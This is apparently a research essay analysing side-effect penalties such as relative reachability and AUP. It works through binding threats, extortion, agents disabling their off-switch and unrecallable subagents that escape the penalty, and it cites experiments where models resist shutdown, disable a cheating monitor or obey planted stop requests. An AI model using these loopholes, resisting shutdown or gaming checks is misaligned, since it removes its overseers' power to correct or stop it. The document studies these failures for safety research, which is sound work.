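Escrow binds a buyer so that a seller will cooperate, whereas Schelling's house buyer makes a binding bet to force the seller to give way. The standard model for this is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other down the middle of a road. A driver who keeps going while the other swerves wins. If both swerve, nobody wins, and if neither does, they crash, which is the worst outcome for both. Each would swerve if sure that the other would keep going, so one of them can win by pulling off the steering wheel and throwing it out of the window, as long as the other driver sees it happen. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a post about how advanced AI systems might bind themselves, gives the discarded wheel as an example of a commitment mechanism.

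Throwing away the steering wheel works only for the driver who does it first, because two drivers without steering wheels will crash. Something similar can happen between programs. *Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (2024) describes participants in a blockchain who gain by binding themselves to conditional threats. It assumes that the attacker commits before anyone else, and leaves open what would happen if everybody could commit.

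### The penalty for winning at Chicken

Suppose two driverless trucks approach a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. Either can lock its controls so that it cannot brake, then broadcast proof of this. Our agent drives one truck, and the other truck will lock its controls in a moment unless the agent does so first. Three outcomes are possible: the agent crosses first, the agent yields, or the trucks crash. As with escrow, we apply the published definitions ourselves, using one state or auxiliary goal per outcome and no discounting.

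| Outcome | Attainable if the agent waits | Attainable if the agent commits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent crosses first | 0 | 1 |
| Agent yields | 1 | 0 |
| Trucks crash | 1 | 0 |

If the agent waits, the other truck commits, and the agent can only yield or crash. If the agent commits, the other truck stops, and the agent can only cross first. Committing therefore makes two outcomes unreachable and one reachable. A decrease-only penalty counts just the two losses, which average to 2/3 over the three outcomes. A two-sided penalty also counts the gain, which raises the average to 1.

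One of the two losses is the ability to crash. It counts as much as the ability to yield because neither formula marks a crash as bad. RR gives every state equal weight unless designers add weights, and a randomly drawn auxiliary goal is as likely to reward a crash as a safe stop. If the agent's model distinguished ten kinds of crash, the agent would lose access to eleven of twelve outcomes, and the decrease-only penalty would rise to 0.92. Giving crashes zero weight would lower the penalty to 1/2.

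The gain appears because the chance to commit is about to disappear. In the escrow example, the agent could commit later, so committing never made anything more attainable. If the other truck were slow and the agent could safely wait, all three outcomes would be attainable after a no-op, and both versions of the penalty would be 2/3. The two-sided version thus adds 1/3 for winning a race to commit first. Discouraging this seems reasonable, since such a race leaves little time to check whether the commitment is wise.

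Whether the agent commits depends on how the penalty is scaled. Suppose that crossing first is worth 1 more than yielding. With the averages above, the agent yields when β is above 1.5 for the decrease-only penalty and above 1 for the two-sided one. With the scaling that Turner and colleagues use, the total change is 3 and the scale is 2. At their default λ of 0.67, the penalty is 1.005, slightly more than the gain of 1 from crossing first, so the agent yields, although it went ahead with the escrow deal.

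An agent that always yields is safe on the bridge, but any rival without a penalty can exploit it. People would discourage commitment because it risks a crash, but the penalty falls as that risk rises, because the agent keeps more of its ability to crash. If there is a 10 percent chance that the other truck misses the broadcast and locks its controls too, the values after committing are 0.9, 0 and 0.1. The decrease-only penalty falls from 0.67 to 0.63 and the two-sided penalty from 1 to 0.93. If a crash were certain, both would be 1/3.

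An inaction rollout removes this perverse slope, but the penalty then doesn't depend on the chance of a crash at all. If a truck stops at the bridge when it receives no commands, a forecast that runs past the meeting compares a world where the agent yielded with one where it crossed or crashed. The penalty is 1/3 if it counts only losses and 2/3 if it counts both losses and gains. A larger model would do better because it would also count as losses the later deliveries that a wrecked truck cannot make.

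### A threat that works leaves no trace

The driver without a steering wheel will keep going whatever the other does. A deterrent is conditional, and the one who makes it hopes never to have to act on it. Suppose an AI manages a farm's herd, which grazes a pasture that a neighbor's herd could also use. The AI connects a tank of brine to a sensor on the neighbor's gate. If the neighbor's herd comes through, the brine floods the pasture and ruins it, and neither the AI nor the farmer can disconnect the device. (A threat carried out by a separate machine raises further problems, but the arithmetic is the same for any binding threat.)

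There are four possible end states, since the pasture can be healthy or ruined and the neighbor's herd can be in or out. The AI could always ruin the pasture without the device, so the device gives it no new power to do damage. But the device does remove one end state, in which the neighbor's herd grazes a healthy pasture.

If the neighbor has no use for the pasture and would have stayed away anyway, that state was never going to occur. The AI can reach the same states with or without the device, so the penalty is zero. The one exception is if the AI could have invited the neighbor in. It can no longer do so safely, and RR is 1/4.

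Now suppose the neighbor means to stay away, but there is a 1 percent chance that the gate blows open and the herd wanders in. The chance of a healthy pasture with the neighbor's herd in it is 0.01 without the device and zero with it. Averaged over four states, RR is 0.0025, or 1 percent of what it would be if the herd were certain to come.

Finally, suppose the neighbor was about to move in and the device keeps the herd out. Without the device, the AI could reach only the two states with the neighbor in. With it, the AI can reach only the two with the neighbor out. The decrease-only penalty is 1/2 and the two-sided penalty is 1, which is substantial. But apart from the cost, the AI would receive the same penalty for paying the neighbor to graze elsewhere for good, because the penalty depends on where the herd ends up, not on whether the neighbor stayed away for money or out of fear.

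Counting a 1 percent chance of ruin as 1 percent of ruin has some merit. People usually weigh risk that way, and a hundred such threats would add up to the full amount. But it also favors more terrible threats. Suppose a milder device would do damage that RR puts at 0.05, and the neighbor would ignore the threat one time in five. The expected penalty for that damage is 0.01, four times as much as for the brine. By the logic of deterrence, a frightening enough threat does less harm on average because it rarely has to be carried out.

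The argument depends on the 1 percent figure being right, and that figure comes from the agent's own model. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* points out that automated nuclear deterrence has led to mistaken near-launches because of details nobody foresaw, such as unusual weather. An agent that hasn't considered the wind will assign zero probability to the gate blowing open, so its penalty won't count that outcome.

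RR is also capped, because it averages losses that cannot exceed 1. At a 1 percent risk, even a device that would destroy everything the agent could reach adds at most 0.01β to the penalty. With β at 1.3, the agent refuses to lock money in escrow for a deal worth 1, yet a 1 percent risk of total ruin adds no more than 0.013 to the penalty for a threat. Penalizing the threat as heavily as certain ruin is penalized now would require multiplying β by 100, and the agent would then do almost nothing. AUP has the same problem with λ. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which builds on AUP, lists among the original method's limitations the lack of a principled way to choose λ to meet a safety target and the lack of any guarantee about how often the agent will violate that target.

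Simple machines may also handle threats better than other commitments. According to *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, committing to extortion is generally harder than committing to cooperation, because many ways of proving one's intentions need some help from the other side. A trading partner has a reason to check a contract, while the target of a threat would prefer not to learn of it. Crude automatic devices are an exception, according to the post, because they suit destructive threats well but may be unable to represent a complicated trade. A brine tank, for example, needs no inspection clause, and the agent incurs almost no penalty for it if nobody opens the gate.

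### Why looking further ahead does not help

Inaction rollouts exist to catch harm that arrives after the action that caused it, so they might seem to be the obvious remedy. Krakovna and colleagues define the rollout value of a state s, for a given source of value x, as

RVₓ(s) = (1 − γ) · Σₖ γᵏ · Vₓ(sₖ)

where sₖ is the state k steps later if the agent does nothing, and Vₓ is the reachability or attainable utility there.

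In the pasture example, the penalty compares a forecast that starts with the device armed and one that starts without it. In the first, the neighbor sees the device and keeps the herd at home, so the gate stays shut and the grass keeps growing. In the second, the neighbor may also stay away, and then the forecasts match, or may move in, and then they differ by the position of the herd. Neither forecast includes the ruined pasture, however many steps it covers.

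The vase on the conveyor belt was going to break, so the forecast only had to run long enough to include that moment, but the agent expects that the pasture will not be ruined. If the chance of an accident is 1 percent, a forecast that averages over possible futures gives the ruined pasture 1 percent of the weight, and one that follows only the most likely future gives it none. The recursive formula that Krakovna and colleagues use to compute rollout values assumes a deterministic environment, so it cannot represent an outcome that has only a chance of happening.

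A rollout can add up a small recurring risk. Suppose the gate has a one in 10,000 chance of blowing open at each step. With γ at 0.99, arming the device lowers the rollout value of a healthy pasture by about 1 percent. Over 10,000 steps the chance of an accident is 63 percent, but the penalty stays at about 1 percent of the harm because the discount gives later steps almost no weight.

If the gate does open, the stepwise baseline adds no further penalty. The AI did nothing at that step, which is also what the baseline assumes, so the two worlds are identical and both have a ruined pasture. The baseline also includes the neighbor's retreat, so the retreat isn't penalized either. Turner and colleagues chose this baseline partly to allow for other agents' responses, such as people rearranging things after the agent has acted, but it also allows for responses the agent has extracted by a threat.

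The inaction baseline penalizes the ruin when it happens and again at every step afterwards. An agent that plans ahead would count these penalties when deciding whether to arm the device, but it would multiply their total by its own estimate of the chance that the gate will open.

### Would an AUP agent practice extortion?

In a related online discussion, a commenter asked whether an impact measure could stop an AI from deliberately causing extreme suffering as part of a bargaining or extortion scheme. Turner thought that AUP would, because an AUP agent has a strong reason to avoid anything that changes how likely people are to leave it switched on, and it could hardly extort its overseers without their noticing.

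The commenter objected that causing suffering might take little physical effort compared with the AI's ordinary work, so extortion could be the lowest-impact way to reach some goals. The AI might also extort a different group of people and make their silence part of the demand, or demand that its overseers leave it running.

Turner answered that AUP measures changes in what the agent can attain, however small the physical act, so the penalty also applies to any power the agent gains through extortion. The demand to be left running would not be credible, because AUP judges each action as if the agent then stopped acting, and people would know that the threat was the last step in its plan. Turner was reluctant to rule out every scenario, and added that preventing temporary harms was not AUP's main purpose.

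The argument about power requires three conditions. The penalty must be two-sided, since standard RR doesn't penalize gains. The proceeds must be useful for many goals, as money is. A neighbor's absence from one pasture may be all that the task requires while doing little for the auxiliary goals. Finally, the gain must be large compared with the reward. Under Turner and colleagues' scaling, doubling the agent's attainable utility for every auxiliary goal incurs a penalty of λ, or 0.67 at the default, so extortion that earned a reward of 1 would still be worthwhile.

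The opportunity must also be about to lapse, as in Chicken. If the AI could make the same demand tomorrow, its attainable utilities already include nearly all of the proceeds, so the penalty for extorting today would be small.

Turner's point about credibility is sound for a spoken threat. If the agent says it will ruin the pasture and then stops acting, the pasture is safe. But a binding commitment is designed to stay in force even if the agent never acts again, just as the brine tank stays connected. The argument about overseers fails if they approve of the threat. A farmer who dislikes the neighbor may welcome the device, and then arming it would not hasten the AI's shutdown.

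### Writing the threat down exactly

In economics, *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (Gudmundsson and Hougaard, 2026) gives a precise way to describe conditional commitments. It studies games in which each player chooses a rule instead of a move. The rule, called a reaction function R, assigns one of the player's own actions to every combination of the other players' actions. An outcome can occur only if it is a fixed point, meaning that each player's action is the one their rule prescribes in response to everyone else's.

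With two players and two actions each, a player has four reaction functions. In the pasture game, the AI's rule has one entry for the neighbor staying out and one for the neighbor coming in. The harmless rule is "leave the pasture alone" in both entries. The threat is "leave it alone" in the first entry and "ruin it" in the second. Throwing away the steering wheel is a constant function, with "keep going" in both entries.

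If the neighbor stays out, the harmless rule and the threat produce the same outcome and differ only in an entry that is never used. RR and AUP miss this difference because they weight each entry by the probability that the neighbor's behavior will select it, while a threat deters the neighbor through the entry with the lowest probability.

Gudmundsson and Hougaard prove that in a two-player game, reaction functions with such unused entries can support any outcome that gives both players at least their maxmin payoffs. A player's maxmin payoff is the most they can guarantee whatever the other does. Each player promises to play their part if the other does, and otherwise to do whatever hurts the other most. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means cooperating if and only if the other player cooperates. The result assumes that players judge a set of rules by the fixed point they like best. This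 assumption matters because when both players follow this rule, mutual defection is also a fixed point.

In practice, each player would deploy a smart contract containing the rule, with a deposit that caps what the player can spend. Another contract would then find a fixed point, make the payments and return the rest. In a game about funding a public good, one such rule is to match the average of the others' contributions, rounded down. If everyone else uses this rule, a player who refuses to pay brings all contributions down to zero. The rule is therefore also a mild threat, but while everyone pays, a side-effect penalty cannot distinguish it from a threat to burn down the project.

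Gudmundsson and Hougaard call a reaction function safe if it gives the player at least the maxmin payoff whatever the others do, even if they take actions that they will not take in equilibrium. Suppose the pasture is worth 3 to the AI's farm if its herd grazes there alone, 1 if it shares, and 0 if the grass is dead. The AI can guarantee 1 by leaving the pasture alone. The threat is unsafe because it would give the AI 0 if the neighbor came in, however unlikely that is. Throwing away the steering wheel is unsafe for the same reason. The valve order is safe if the contract releases the money only after an inspection and otherwise returns it, but unsafe if the contract releases the money for any parcel, whatever is inside.

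The test has a serious gap, because it measures only the payoffs of the player making the commitment. If the farm has plenty of other grazing, it loses nothing by ruining the shared pasture, so the threat counts as safe even if it would bankrupt the neighbor.

AUP could borrow the idea without this gap by scoring each auxiliary goal on the most the agent can guarantee whatever the neighbor does, instead of the most it can expect. The score for keeping the pasture healthy would then fall from 1 to 0 as soon as the AI armed the device, even if the neighbor was certain to stay away. But AUP would also penalize useful commitments more. In the escrow example, the agent could no longer count on the seller to deliver, so the penalty for locking the money would rise from 2λ/3 to λ.

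## Disabling the off-switch

The brine tank works as a threat because neither the AI nor the farmer can disconnect it. An AI could make all its plans equally hard to stop by disabling its own off-switch. A supplier would then worry less about the manufacturer cancelling an order, because nobody there could stop the AI from completing it. Most commitments limit the options of whoever makes them, but this one leaves the AI free to change its mind and removes only its principal's power to step in.

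### Two gridworlds with a switch

Turner and colleagues tested their penalties on this case in a gridworld called Correction. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square, but the environment shuts it down after two time steps unless it first disables the off-switch by touching it. Two steps are too few to reach the goal, so the agent must disable the switch to finish its task. Doing so takes 2 points off a performance score that is hidden from the agent. The agent therefore scores best by leaving the switch alone and being shut down before it reaches the goal.

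Krakovna and colleagues ran a version of the same test, called Survival Incentive. They left out the stepwise inaction baseline because their method for computing rollouts assumes a deterministic environment, and this one isn't.

| Penalty | Correction | Survival Incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Full AUP (two-sided, stepwise inaction baseline, rollouts) | Leaves switch alone | Not tested |
| Two-sided AUP, inaction baseline | Leaves switch alone | Leaves switch alone |
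| Two-sided RR, inaction baseline | Not tested | Leaves switch alone |
| Standard RR (decrease-only), inaction baseline | Disables switch | Disables switch |
| Decrease-only AUP, stepwise inaction baseline | Disables switch | Not tested |
| Decrease-only AUP, inaction baseline | Not tested | Disables switch |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Disables switch | Leaves switch alone |
| Model-free AUP (no rollouts) | Disables switch | Not tested |

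The two papers disagree only about the starting-state baseline, probably mostly because they set the penalty's weight differently. Turner and colleagues report that their starting-state agent leaves the switch alone only when the weight, λ, is above 1, well over their default. Krakovna and colleagues kept the best-performing weight for each test, which could have been high enough for the agent to pass.

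Such a pass means little, because an agent with λ above 1 never finishes its task anyway and so has no use for the extra time that disabling the switch would provide. Krakovna and colleagues suggest another reason the agent might leave the switch alone. Disabling it is irreversible and so counts as a departure from the starting state. But the agent is on in the starting state, so accepting shutdown is also a departure, and a larger one. Neither paper separates these effects.

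### Why a penalty on losses fails

RR and decrease-only AUP fail because staying on is almost entirely a gain compared with being shut down, which is why Turner and colleagues penalized gains. They expected RR to pass if it used a two-sided measure and the stepwise baseline. The Survival Incentive results support the part about the two-sided measure, since two-sided RR passed with the inaction baseline.

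Suppose a gridworld has 100 states, one of which is "switched off". An agent that is switched off can reach only that state, while an agent that disables the switch can reach 60 of the others. Disabling the switch therefore makes one state unreachable and 60 reachable, so the decrease-only penalty is 0.01 and the two-sided penalty is 0.61.

The simple unreachability penalty, which failed the Box test, does better here. With the inaction baseline, the baseline state is the one where the agent is switched off. Disabling the switch makes that state unreachable, so the penalty is at its maximum of 1. In Krakovna and colleagues' tests, agents with this penalty did not disable the switch. A decrease-only RR penalty could have the same effect if designers gave the switched-off state a large enough weight, but they would have to specify in advance that the switch matters.

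*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which shows that an agent will reliably prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses the button. The proof makes six assumptions about the agent's preferences and planning, one of which is that the agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it has tampered with the button. A two-sided penalty breaks this assumption by penalizing the tampering itself.

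### A penalty of 1 or of 250

Model-free AUP also penalizes gains, but it still failed. This version learns by trial and error and has no model to forecast with, so it can compare an action only with doing nothing for one step. Turner and colleagues explain the failure using a single auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 for each time step the agent is on. At their default γ of 0.996, staying on forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250.

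An agent that disables the switch at the first step can attain all 250. An agent that does nothing at the first step can still disable the switch at the second, and Turner and colleagues put its attainable utility at γ/(1 − γ), or 249. The two comparisons then give very different penalties:

one step of inaction: 250 − 249 = 1

inaction until shutdown: 250 − 0 = 250

(Strictly, an agent that waits is still on while it waits, so the first difference should arguably be 0. That would make the problem slightly worse.)

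The one-step comparison fails because attainable utility assumes that after the no-op, the agent will do whatever best serves the auxiliary goal, which here means disabling the switch. The baseline therefore already includes the behavior that the penalty should discourage. If the agent waited until the second step to disable the switch, doing nothing at that point would lead straight to shutdown, so even a one-step comparison would give nearly the full penalty. The agent avoids that penalty by disabling the switch earlier.

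A rollout corrects the comparison, but disabling the switch can still be worthwhile for the agent despite the penalty. Under the published scaling, a penalty of 250 subtracts about λ, or 0.67, from the agent's return. Reaching the goal ends the episode, which subtracts another 0.67. By our calculation, the total of 1.34 exceeds the reward of 1, so the agent leaves the switch alone. If the reward were 2, or if reaching the goal didn't end the episode, the agent would do better by disabling the switch. The inaction baseline is a stronger deterrent because it applies the penalty again at every step the agent remains on.

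### What researchers have tested since

These experiments date from 2018 and 2019. Some researchers have since looked for ways to remove the incentive to resist instead of penalizing resistance. *Corrigibility Transformation*, in its August 2026 version, proposes giving an agent a free option to reject any change to its goal, including shutdown. Either way, the agent receives the reward it would expect if it rejected the change, plus a small bonus if it accepts. It considers only this immediate reward, so it gains nothing by preventing the change.

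The paper tests this in a gridworld with two kinds of tile that can send shutdown signals, one authorized and one not. A well-behaved agent disables only the unauthorized kind. Agents with the transformed goal usually behaved this way, while agents trained in more standard ways almost never did, even when the designers rewarded them for accepting updates or hard-coded them to accept.

In the paper's experiment, three language models could pass coding tests only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if their written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. When the prompt explained how to disable the monitor, they disabled it 73 percent of the time. When the prompt described the transformed goal, they did so 1 percent of the time. They still cheated about 90 percent of the time, so the change made them accept shutdown but did not make them behave better beforehand.

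Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues measured how often language models resist shutdown without any such treatment. In their experiment, which Thorstad discusses, they gave thirteen models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Three of the most capable models resisted between 88 and 95 percent of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 2 percent or less in two of them, but only to 72 percent in the third, Grok 4. Thorstad considers this weak evidence about catastrophic situations because the experiment used a single task in which continuing did no harm, and because clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in a DeepMind follow-up.

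In a wider test, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026) inserted stop requests into recordings of 150 software tasks and developer sessions, and gave models a tool for checking that each request came from the authorized operator. Across 63,000 trials, the seven models tested failed to comply in 0.8 to 3.6 percent of cases, depending on the set of tasks. The highest rate for a single model was Qwen 3.8 27B's 11.7 percent on one set. Some models refused even after confirming the operator's signature. Kimi K3, for example, asked to postpone a shutdown because it had finished a fix but not submitted it.

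Without the tool, the models resisted much more often, and Qwen's rate on the same tasks rose to 47.5 percent. Some models also stopped for people who had no right to stop them. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32 fake requests the researchers had planted in files and query results. The gridworlds don't have this problem, because anyone who presses the switch is assumed to have the right to.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* is a successor to AUP for language-model agents. It keeps the sum of absolute differences but replaces attainable utilities with scores from a group of overseers, which can be smaller models or simple rules. It raises λ after each bad outcome and lowers it after each good one, so that the long-run rate of bad outcomes approaches a target the designer chooses. But limiting the average rate of failure offers little protection against an agent disabling its off-switch,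 because a single failure of that kind prevents the overseers from correcting the next one.

### Contracts that outlast the AI

An AI could pass all of these tests and still leave its principal bound by a contract, as the purchasing AI does with the valve order. Shutdown might even make things worse if only the AI's account has the right to cancel or to reject a faulty delivery, because nobody could then do either.

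In Biyani and colleagues' tests, the request closest to a revocation was a message that the requesting team had canceled the task and would not merge the model's changes. Models complied with this request more reliably than with any other. However, the team had not yet accepted the work and could still discard it. The test measures whether the model will stop, on the assumption that the team can reverse what the model has done.

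*Corrigibility Transformation* acknowledges that an agent that accepts correction may do significant damage before anyone tries to correct it, and points to conservative methods such as AUP as a possible remedy. But the rollout that lets AUP pass the Correction test can also keep it from counting an irrevocable contract as high-impact.

Suppose the agent in the escrow example faces shutdown within two steps, as in Correction. It locks its money at the first step and leaves the switch alone. A rollout to step 9 compares a world where it locked the money with one where it did nothing. The agent is off in both by then, so it can attain nothing and the penalty is zero. A one-step comparison would detect the lock, because it assumes that the agent could still disable the switch and spend the money.

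| Comparison | Penalty for disabling the switch, as a multiple of λ | Penalty for locking the money, as a multiple of λ |
|---|---|---|
| One step of inaction | 0.004 | 0.67 |
| Rollout past shutdown | 1.00 | 0 |

Summing over the whole rollout, as Krakovna and colleagues do, helps very little, because with γ at 0.996 the two steps before shutdown carry only 0.8 percent of the total weight.

These figures, which we derived from the definitions, suggest a problem with any agent that will soon stop running. If the manufacturer plans to retire its purchasing AI on Friday, the AI could tie up the company's money on Thursday with almost no penalty. Many software agents stop after a single task, so a forecast that extends past the end of the task would miss any contract they leave behind.

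Designers could let the auxiliary goals keep collecting reward from the state of the world after shutdown, or measure what the principal can attain instead. The first option weakens the penalty for disabling the switch, because the agent no longer loses all its auxiliary reward when it is off. Krakovna and colleagues note that their results do not carry over to another gridworld, where an interrupted agent gets stuck but the episode continues. How designers represent "off" affects both problems.

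### Ranking the switch above the task

In the off-switch game, the standard theoretical model of shutdown, an agent lets a human intervene because it is unsure what it should want and treats the human's choice as evidence. *The Oversight Game* (2025) contrasts this with Nayebi's design, which doesn't depend on that uncertainty. Nayebi gives the agent five separate scores and weights them so that the more important ones take precedence.

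| Rank | Score | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off |
| 2 | Switch access | 0 if the chance that the off-switch works is unchanged, otherwise negative |
| 3 | Truthfulness | +1 if everything the agent says is true, otherwise −1 |
| 4 | Low impact | 0 for no impact, down to −1 |
| 5 | Task | Between −B and B |

The fourth score is a variant of AUP for an agent that cannot observe the whole state of the world. Each auxiliary function gives a state a value between 0 and 1. The agent calculates each function's expected value under its beliefs before and after acting, and the penalty is the average absolute change.

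The total is α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅, where the U's are the scores and the α's are weights in decreasing order. The weights must also satisfy three conditions:

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₄ > (2B/|c|)α₅

Here c is the smallest nonzero impact that the fourth score can measure. The last condition ensures that even an impact of c outweighs anything the agent could gain from its task.

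Nayebi's first theorem concerns a single round in which the agent can act, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait. If it waits, the human either approves or switches it off. Under the three conditions, every optimal agent waits, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and minimizes its impact, and only then considers the task. Nayebi also shows that this doesn't guarantee a good outcome, because a human who approves everything can approve a harmful action, and the agent will carry it out. To guarantee that people benefit on average, Nayebi assumes that the human switches the agent off whenever its action would be worse than shutdown, and that immediate shutdown does no harm on average.

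The second theorem allows for mistakes. If the learned scores differ from the true ones by at most ε_model, and the agent's plan falls short of the best one by at most ε_ctrl, the chance of a safety failure is at most C(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model). The constant C is smaller when the gaps between the weights are larger.

The third theorem extends the result to many rounds and to subagents, which must inherit the same five scores. It needs much stronger assumptions. Each safety margin, which measures how far the weights exceed what the three conditions require, must be greater than 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the largest possible reward in one round. Nayebi notes that adjusting the weights can achieve this only if γ is below 1/2, and for the impact score the limit is 1/3 or lower. Otherwise, designers have to clip the rewards. At Turner and colleagues' γ of 0.996, each margin would have to exceed 498M,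 but under the definitions, every margin is below 2M.

The error bound also grows quickly with the number of rounds. With γ at 0.3 and ten rounds, it multiplies the error terms by about 73,000, so the scores would have to be extremely accurate. The guarantee of benefit to humans is weaker still, because it requires the expected task value in every safe round to be at least B, the highest possible value. Even then, the formula allows no error.

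### What the ranking does about a contract

Nayebi's agent would ask the manager before signing the valve order. This improves on RR and AUP, which have no term for permission, because the manager could notice a bad clause and refuse. But if the manager approves the contract and finds the mistake a week later, the deference score doesn't help, because the agent did wait for approval.

The switch-access score doesn't penalize the contract either, because signing it doesn't affect the off-switch. The agent would score a perfect 0 however much money it had put beyond the manager's reach.

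The impact score depends on the auxiliary functions, and Nayebi's proofs don't require any particular choice of them. If none of them tracks whether the manufacturer can recover its money, the contract's impact score is 0. If one of a hundred does, and signing lowers its value from 1 to 0, the score is 0.01. If B is 1 and this is the smallest impact the score can register, α₄ must be more than 200 times α₅. The penalty for signing then exceeds 2α₅, the whole difference between the best and worst task outcomes, so no contract could be valuable enough to justify signing.

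The ranking thus turns the penalty into a ban, even for contracts that the manager wants, because a request from the manager can raise only the task score, which comes last. The ranking may also affect what the agent chooses to tell the manager. The proof of the first theorem assumes that the agent can always find a truthful message that leads to zero impact. In the one-round game, if signing has an impact and shutdown has none, the only such messages lead the manager to refuse. The agent would then have a reason to mention every true fact that counts against the deal and leave out the rest.

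Nayebi's many-round version also has a "control meter" that runs from 0 to 1 and represents how much control people have lost. Designers assign each action a risk, which raises the meter. A corrigible agent may not choose an action that raises the expected reading above what it would be after a no-op. Since a no-op has zero risk, the rule forbids signing a contract if designers assign signing any positive risk, and otherwise doesn't restrict it.

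Designers could use the meter to permit the valve order and forbid a Dead Hand, but they would have to rate each kind of contract themselves. Side-effect penalties were supposed to make that sort of work unnecessary.

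## Handing the task to a machine that cannot be recalled

An AI can leave its own off-switch alone and still make a task impossible for anyone to stop, by handing it to a second machine. The escrow program and the brine tank were simple machines of this kind. A more capable one could plan, move around and gather resources, and a side-effect penalty ideally should account for those abilities. Stuart Armstrong, who had designed several impact measures, argued in 2020 that AUP does not. AUP measures what the agent itself could do, which excludes the abilities of a subagent outside its control.

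### Nine moves or twenty-eight

The fullest version of the argument, by Armstrong (2020), in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, uses a gridworld with two buttons. A robot earns a reward of 1 the first time any robot steps on the blue button. The red button defines the penalty. There is a single auxiliary goal, which gives a reward of 1 the first time any robot steps on the red button, and the designers want the robot to become no better at achieving it. (The red button does nothing in this world. Armstrong suggests imagining that a robot that spends too long near it has a small chance of escaping its confinement.)

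The penalty at each step is

D = max(V(s) − V(s′), 0)

where V is the robot's attainable utility for the red-button goal, s is the current state, and s′ is the inaction baseline, in which the robot never moved. This is an increase-only penalty. The robot starts 8 moves from the red button, so V(s′) is γ⁸, or 0.66 if γ is 0.95. As long as the robot stays at least 8 moves away, D is zero.

The direct corridor to the blue button runs past the red one. One move from the red button, V(s) is 0.95 and the penalty is 0.29. A robot with a heavy enough penalty takes a long, winding corridor that avoids the penalized squares. That route is 28 moves long, which reduces the reward to 0.95²⁸, or about 0.24.

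The parts of a second robot are nearby. If the first robot assembles it and stays at home, the second can take the direct corridor and reach the blue button in 9 moves. The reward is then 0.95⁹, or about 0.63, not counting the time spent building. Ten turns of building reduce it to 0.38. The plan beats the detour as long as building takes fewer than 19 turns.

When the second robot is one move from the red button, the penalty is still zero, because V(s) covers only the first robot's abilities and the first robot is still 8 moves away. The formula has no term for the second robot's abilities.

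Adding one is hard because the designers would need a way to recognize subagents and to know what each could have done instead. Armstrong gives the example of a boulder rolling past the red button. It makes little sense to ask how well the boulder would do if it decided to turn south. But a machine whose programming fixes its route is not obviously different from the boulder, since momentum fixes the boulder's route too.

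The penalty does depend on some of the second robot's behavior. If the second robot were going to step on the red button, the first could achieve the auxiliary goal just by waiting. V(s) would climb to 1 as the second robot approached, and the penalty would reach 0.34. The penalty started as a limit on the agent's abilities but now limits the subagent's actions, which is a much looser constraint when the subagent is capable. A purchasing program that could empty the company's accounts need not add anything to the penalty if it isn't going to empty them.

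Delegation can even be the least penalized way to finish a task. In the original layout, a one-way door separates the blue button from the corridors. Without the door, a robot nearing the blue button also comes within 8 moves of the red one, so the first robot incurs a penalty even on the winding route, but none if it stays at home and sends the second robot.

### Why the agent has to let go

Suppose the first robot could shout "go south" and the second would obey. Shouting would be the first robot's best way to get the red button pressed. V(s) would be 0.95 whenever the second robot was one move from the button, and the penalty would be the same as if the first robot had walked there itself. AUP's penalty includes what the agent could do through an obedient subagent, so the agent can avoid the penalty by using a subagent only if it gives up control of it.

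Giving up control also makes delegation credible to outsiders, as with Schelling's unreachable board of directors. A supplier has little reason to retool for a purchasing program that the AI could recall tomorrow. If the AI can't recall it, the supplier can rely on it, at least as far as anyone understands what the program will do. Giving up the power to recall the program therefore reassures the supplier and also stops AUP from counting the program's abilities. An AI that only wanted to make a trustworthy deal could use this loophole by accident.

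The escrow example shows how far this can distort the penalty. Suppose that instead of locking its money, the AI launches a program it cannot stop, which will order the valve on credit in the manufacturer's name. The AI still has its own money, so it can still buy A or B, and it could already obtain D. None of the three auxiliary goals becomes easier or harder to achieve, so by our calculation the AUP penalty is zero, compared with 2λ/3 for the lock. Yet the lock limits the manufacturer's loss to a known sum, while the program may be able to keep borrowing.

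RR does better here, provided that the states record whether the program is running. Before the launch, the AI can reach states with the program and states without it. Afterwards it can no longer reach the states without it, which are half of the total, so RR is about 0.5, not far below the 0.6 for a permanent lock. RR is penalizing irrevocability itself, so the penalty disappears if the AI keeps the power to shut the program down, which is the power the supplier wanted it to give up.

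### Once the machine is running

The two-button gridworld uses the inaction baseline. Under the stepwise inaction baseline, which Turner and colleagues chose for AUP, the subagent has even more freedom. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, another of Armstrong's posts, explains why, and the reason is visible in the AUP formula. If the agent does nothing, a is the no-op, so every difference in the sum is

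Q_i(s, no-op) − Q_i(s, no-op) = 0

An agent that creates a subagent and then stays idle incurs no further penalty, whatever the subagent does. Changing the measure of impact doesn't help, because the actual state and the baseline state are the same, and any sensible distance between a state and itself is zero. RR fails in the same way, as does "twenty billion questions", an older proposal to list billions of facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka (Naiff and Goel's example), and penalize the agent for changing them. In an environment with some randomness, the measured distance may still be above zero, but part of it is chance variation unrelated to the agent.

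The feature that stops an agent from undoing its own good work thus also leaves a subagent's later effects unpenalized. Any penalty for them has to apply when the agent creates the subagent or earlier, so the agent's forecast at creation has to include what the subagent will do.

Inaction rollouts are supposed to provide such a forecast. Armstrong and a commenter discussed them using an earlier example, from *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*. In that example, certain squares along a corridor permanently give a robot the ability to teleport, which represents becoming very powerful. Only a robot that can teleport can reach the red button. A penalized robot zigzags down the corridor to stay two moves from the nearest of these squares, while its subagent heads straight for one.

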